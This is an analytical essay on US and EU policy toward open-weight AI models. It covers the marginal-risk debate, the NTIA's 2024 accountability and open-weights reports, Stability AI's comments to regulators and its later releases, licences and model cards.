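Almost any useful technology can do harm, so supporters of open models prefer to ask about marginal risk, the harm an open model makes possible beyond what people could already do with search engines, existing software and closed models. Publishing a language model may add very little risk if it only summarises a dangerous text already in libraries, but a lot if it gives an untrained person an ability that previously took years to acquire.

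Brooks proposed a version of this test in late 2023. He asked policymakers to assess the "incremental risk" of catastrophic misuse, work out how much would remain after mitigations throughout the supply chain, and weigh the benefits of open access against the drawbacks of restricting it. He concluded that, "on the available evidence", existing AI should remain "presumptively open". In a later consultation, the Open Technology Institute (2024), part of the think tank New America, also recommended studying the marginal risk of open models and describing observable harms precisely.

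This supplies the premise missing from the company's argument, but it doesn't always favour openness. Before 2022, people who wanted to make sexual images of someone with AI had cruder tools, such as face-swapping software. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) describes the arrival of open-source image models in 2021 and 2022 as a "significant step-change" that enabled wider misuse by people with and without technical skills. It also cites the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, which had identified over 20,000 suspected AI-generated images. That count doesn't separate open models from closed ones, so it can't measure the marginal risk by itself. The step-change is better evidence because it compares open models with what people had before. For this kind of abuse, the added harm appears to be substantial, even though an image generator isn't a catastrophic risk in the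 sense Brooks used.

Brooks limited his test to catastrophic misuse, which leaves out the harm with the strongest evidence against models like Stability AI's. If policymakers applied the test to all serious harm, they would have to count the damage from Stable Diffusion, though they might still decide that the model's benefits outweighed it.

Marginal risk also depends on which models are already available when the comparison is made. After one image model has spread, a second of similar ability adds little risk. A slightly better model can then be justified by comparison with the second, and repeating this could lead to a model that nobody would have agreed to publish at the start. Restricting only the latest model might not help much either, so the most important decision is whether to release the first model with a new capability.

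The two sides disagreed less about the catastrophic risks of current models than about those of future ones. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the dangers of advanced AI, told the NTIA in 2024 that current systems probably didn't pose such risks, mainly because they weren't capable enough. But MIRI (2024) wanted to set a precedent for later systems, under which developers would release weights only if they were confident that this would cause no significant harm. Brooks would have left models open until someone showed that the risk was too high. When the evidence is poor, a developer could therefore publish under Brooks's rule but not under MIRI's. If a government wrongly keeps a model closed, it can change its mind the following year, with a year's research and competition lost, but a developer that wrongly publishes a model can't get it back. This difference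 is a weak reason to restrict a seven-billion-parameter chatbot, but it becomes a much stronger one as models grow more capable.

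## What did policymakers do with these positions?

The NTIA published its *AI Accountability Policy Report* on 27 March 2024, about nine months after Stability AI's comment. The report's eight recommendations for the federal government overlap with much of what the company had asked for, but the NTIA went further on compulsory evaluation. It barely dealt with open models because it had already opened a separate inquiry into them.

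### The March 2024 report

| Subject | Stability AI in 2023 | NTIA in March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk tiers | Match requirements to how and where people use a system | Scale obligations to a system's risks and capabilities |
| Shared responsibility | Give different duties to different kinds of actor | Hold developers and deployers accountable, with information passing both ways |
| Disclosures | Tell users about AI, label its output, publish model cards voluntarily | Standardise model cards and similar documents, and require disclosure in some sectors if necessary |
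| Public computing | Pay for computing and test facilities, and consider a public model | Fund a National AI Research Resource with computing and datasets |
| Independent evaluation | Consider audit requirements for sensitive applications | Require evaluation of high-risk models and systems as needed |
| Certification or licensing before release | No known position on certification; a warning against overbroad rules | Consider it for certain high-risk models and systems |

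The two are close on the first four subjects. On shared responsibility, the NTIA addressed a gap in the company's proposals, which gave a bank with a faulty chatbot no way to warn others using the same model. Goodman wanted deployers to tell developers about the actual effects of their systems, and suggested a national database of AI incidents. The database would be especially useful for open models, since the developer may not know who has a copy.

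Stability AI and the NTIA differ more on evaluation. The company had accepted audits of finished applications, but the NTIA wanted agencies to be able to require them for models too. It reasoned that developers make critical early decisions and know things about a model that deployers don't. Goodman conceded that auditing every high-risk system might not yet be feasible, because there were too few qualified auditors and agreed standards, but expected that requiring audits would help the profession grow.

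On licensing, Goodman thought it impractical to certify all AI systems before release and acknowledged that compulsory certification could favour established companies, a worry close to Stability AI's own. The report still leaves the option open for high-risk models and for sectors such as healthcare and finance. Its executive summary says some high-risk systems "should" face compulsory evaluation or certification, but the detailed recommendation asks only for "additional consideration" of certification before release.

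The NTIA also disagreed with Brooks's view that existing frameworks were sufficient. It expected agencies to need more capacity and possibly new powers, and it advised against relying entirely on voluntary good practice.

The report's agreement with Stability AI doesn't show that the company influenced it. The NTIA's citations of the comment prove that someone there read it and found usable examples of voluntary measures, but not that it changed anyone's mind. Goodman cites about twenty commenters in support of matching obligations to risk and four for the worry that licensing would hurt competition, and Stability AI is in neither list. These lists are only examples, so the omissions don't prove that the NTIA ignored the company. But the NTIA would very likely have recommended risk tiers without Stability AI's comment, because so many others asked for them and international frameworks already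 used them.

### The inquiry into open weights

In October 2023, President Biden directed the Commerce Department, through Executive Order 14110, to consult the public on "dual-use foundation models" with widely available weights. Dual-use foundation models are large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security or public safety, for example by helping amateurs make biological weapons. NTIA (2024) opened the consultation on 26 February, a month before it published the accountability report. In the request, it named Stability AI among the developers whose large public models had fostered a more open ecosystem. NTIA received 332 comments, less than a quarter as many as it had received on accountability.

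Stability AI's response, *Comments on Dual Use Foundation AI Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, contains much more data than the company's Senate papers. The company reported over 150 million downloads of its models and a community of more than 300,000 developers and creators, using February 2024 figures from Hugging Face and the chat platform Discord. The download figure doesn't measure the number of users, since one developer may download the same model many times.

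The number of developers who publish their own versions of a model is a better measure of grassroots activity. Stability AI counted 1,417 developers on Hugging Face who had released 2,036 variants of SDXL, one of its image models. Only 128 had released variants of StableLM, its language model. Those variants had about 18,550 downloads, compared with 11.6 million for variants of Meta's Llama. By its own count, at least, Stability AI mattered a great deal in open image generation but very little in open language models.

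The comment's main cost figure was an estimate, based on Hugging Face's prices, that training a language model with 70 billion parameters on rented computers might cost nearly $5 million. This supports the claim that free weights save small firms money. Stability AI also cited a 2023 survey by Predibase, an AI infrastructure firm, in which over a third of firms called sharing proprietary data a major obstacle to using language models.

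An annex, which Stability AI called illustrative, estimates the economic gain from having both open and closed capable models rather than only closed ones. It assumes that open models increase the use of AI. The comparison overstates the benefit of open models, because even Microsoft's licensing plan would have let developers publish models that were behind the frontier.

Another claim was that small open models could achieve nearly half of GPT-4's performance at about a thousandth of its size. The evidence was a multiple-choice test with four options per question, on which random guessing scores 25%. GPT-4 scored about 86%, and half of that is about 43%, so a model could get more than halfway to that score by guessing.

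### What changed after 2023

In late 2023 Brooks urged caution about licensing. By March 2024 the company considered licensing before development or release "not supportable on the evidence available". It also had better grounds by then for worrying about low thresholds, because Gladstone AI, a consultancy, had proposed licences for models that scored 70% or more on the same multiple-choice test. By Stability AI's count, that would have covered at least 250 open models, whereas OpenAI and Microsoft had in mind only a handful of frontier systems.

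The company also became more sceptical of measuring risk by size. In May 2023 it had treated size as one sign of risk and suggested reports on large-scale training. The executive order then created a reporting rule for models trained with more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). After the order, Stability AI called such thresholds "coarse proxies for risk" and worried that the rule would lead to licensing. The company was clearly less comfortable with reporting once a rule existed, although favouring reporting is compatible with opposing licensing.

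Stability AI also made a legal argument. American export controls generally exempt published, unclassified technology, and courts have been suspicious of rules that require permission to publish software. The company quoted *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*, a case about encryption code, to suggest that restrictions on weights might violate the First Amendment. This precedent is weaker than it looks in the comment, because the appeals court withdrew the opinion in 1999 when it agreed to rehear the case. Programmers also write source code partly for other people to read, which is harder to say of the billions of numbers that a training run produces.

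The comment is more candid about misuse than the Senate papers. Stability AI acknowledged that open models "pose unique challenges" in preventing misuse, and asked the new US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, to study how well models withstand malicious fine-tuning.

Stability AI told the NTIA to assume that open models would soon match closed ones. It reported that the gap had shrunk from 28 months for OpenAI's GPT-2 to about eight for GPT-3.5. GPT-2 is a poor starting point, since OpenAI published the full weights nine months after announcing the model. But the eight-month gap alone is awkward for the company, because if a closed model turned out to be dangerous, the government might have less than a year to decide what to do before anyone could download something similar.

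### The NTIA's answer in July 2024

In July the NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) recommended no restrictions on open weights for the time being. The agency found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. In its fact sheet, NTIA (2024) sounded more favorable to open weights, describing the recommendations as "in support of" making the key components of powerful models widely available.

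The NTIA assessed open weights by their marginal risk and counted weights already published as part of the baseline. For weapons, it judged that no model available in mid-2024 gave people more help than they could find on the internet. For cyberattacks, it thought the added risk was unclear. It also saw benefits in letting more people study AI and in letting users keep their data private, and argued that a ban would cut off the research needed to settle the question.

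It recognised a serious weakness in waiting for evidence, which is that proof of danger might arrive only after a developer had published the weights. NTIA therefore recommended a monitoring programme with three steps:

- **Collect evidence.** The government would support research, test models and, where it had the authority, require audits of certain closed models. It would also decide which models needed testing before anyone published their weights.
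- **Evaluate it.** Officials would choose warning signs for each risk and set a threshold for action. They would also track the "policymaking runway", the time between a closed model gaining an ability and an open model matching it.
- **Act if necessary.** Options would include licensing before release, allowing public access only through hosted services, or prohibiting public release altogether.

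Auditing the closed models first reduces the problem of late evidence, because their abilities show what open models will soon be able to do. It would also put some of the early burden on Stability AI's larger rivals. But the NTIA admitted that the government still lacked the capacity to monitor many of these risks or respond to them effectively.

Stability AI got most of what it wanted on restrictions, including the condition that the government have "significant evidence" before imposing any. It did not get the vigorous promotion of open models it had requested in May 2023. The NTIA considered promoting openness but chose monitoring instead, partly because incentives for openness could worsen the risks.

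The conclusion applies less directly to Stability AI's own models than to larger ones. The executive order covered models with at least tens of billions of parameters, and the NTIA used ten billion as its cut-off. Stability AI's image models had between 800 million and eight billion. The NTIA acknowledged this limitation and noted that people could make a deepfake video on a personal computer. Read strictly, though, its method treated the abuse that smaller image generators already made possible as part of the baseline, so that abuse wouldn't count against a larger model. But the agency added that the existence of one unsafe model was no reason to release another.

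### American and European policy since then

On 20 January 2025, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, the basis for both the reporting rule and the open-weights inquiry. In July 2025 the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* encouraged open-source and open-weight models and left the decision to release them to developers. It assigned the NTIA to help small and medium-sized businesses adopt them. The plan was much closer to Stability AI's 2023 request to promote open models than the NTIA's own report had been. It proposed no licensing regime, but it called for the Commerce Department to evaluate frontier systems for national security risks, in partnership with their developers.

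The European Union adopted binding rules but partly exempted open models. According to Stability AI's 2024 comment, until the last weeks of negotiation the draft AI Act would have required testing, record-keeping and registration for every model, even one fine-tuned by an independent researcher. The final Act exempts developers of free and open-source models from some documentation duties, but since August 2025 it has required them to have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a tenth of the American reporting threshold.

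The training-data summary goes further than Stability AI's definition of openness, which left out training data. It is a sensible addition, since researchers found the abuse images in LAION-5B by examining the dataset, but a summary is far less useful to an investigator than the data itself.

### Stability AI's later releases

Stability AI kept publishing model weights, which matched the argument in its 2023 comment fairly well. In March 2024 it said it would release open audio models, and it released Stable Audio Open in June. In October 2024 it published the weights of Stable Diffusion 3.5, an image model.

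Stability AI's licences became more commercial. Stable Diffusion 2 and SDXL had used OpenRAIL licences, under which large companies pay nothing. Stable Diffusion 3.5 came with the Stability AI Community License, which is free for research and for businesses with annual revenue under $1 million. The independent developers the company had defended before the Senate can still use the model for free, but larger businesses, such as banks, have to negotiate a paid licence. This gives the company a contractual relationship with some of its biggest deployers, which Brooks had said an open developer might lack.

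The company could also lose its European exemption under the new terms. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines exclude licences that restrict use according to the number of users or require separate commercial licences for particular uses. A revenue limit is slightly different, but a licence with one would probably be excluded for the same reason.

Stability AI still publishes model cards, but they now give less information about training data. The card for Stable Diffusion 2.1 names LAION-5B and explains how the developers filtered it. The card for Stable Diffusion 3.5 mentions only a wide variety of data, including synthetic data and filtered public data. Outsiders can't search a dataset that the developer hasn't named, so the kind of check that exposed the problem in LAION-5B would be impossible for the newer model.
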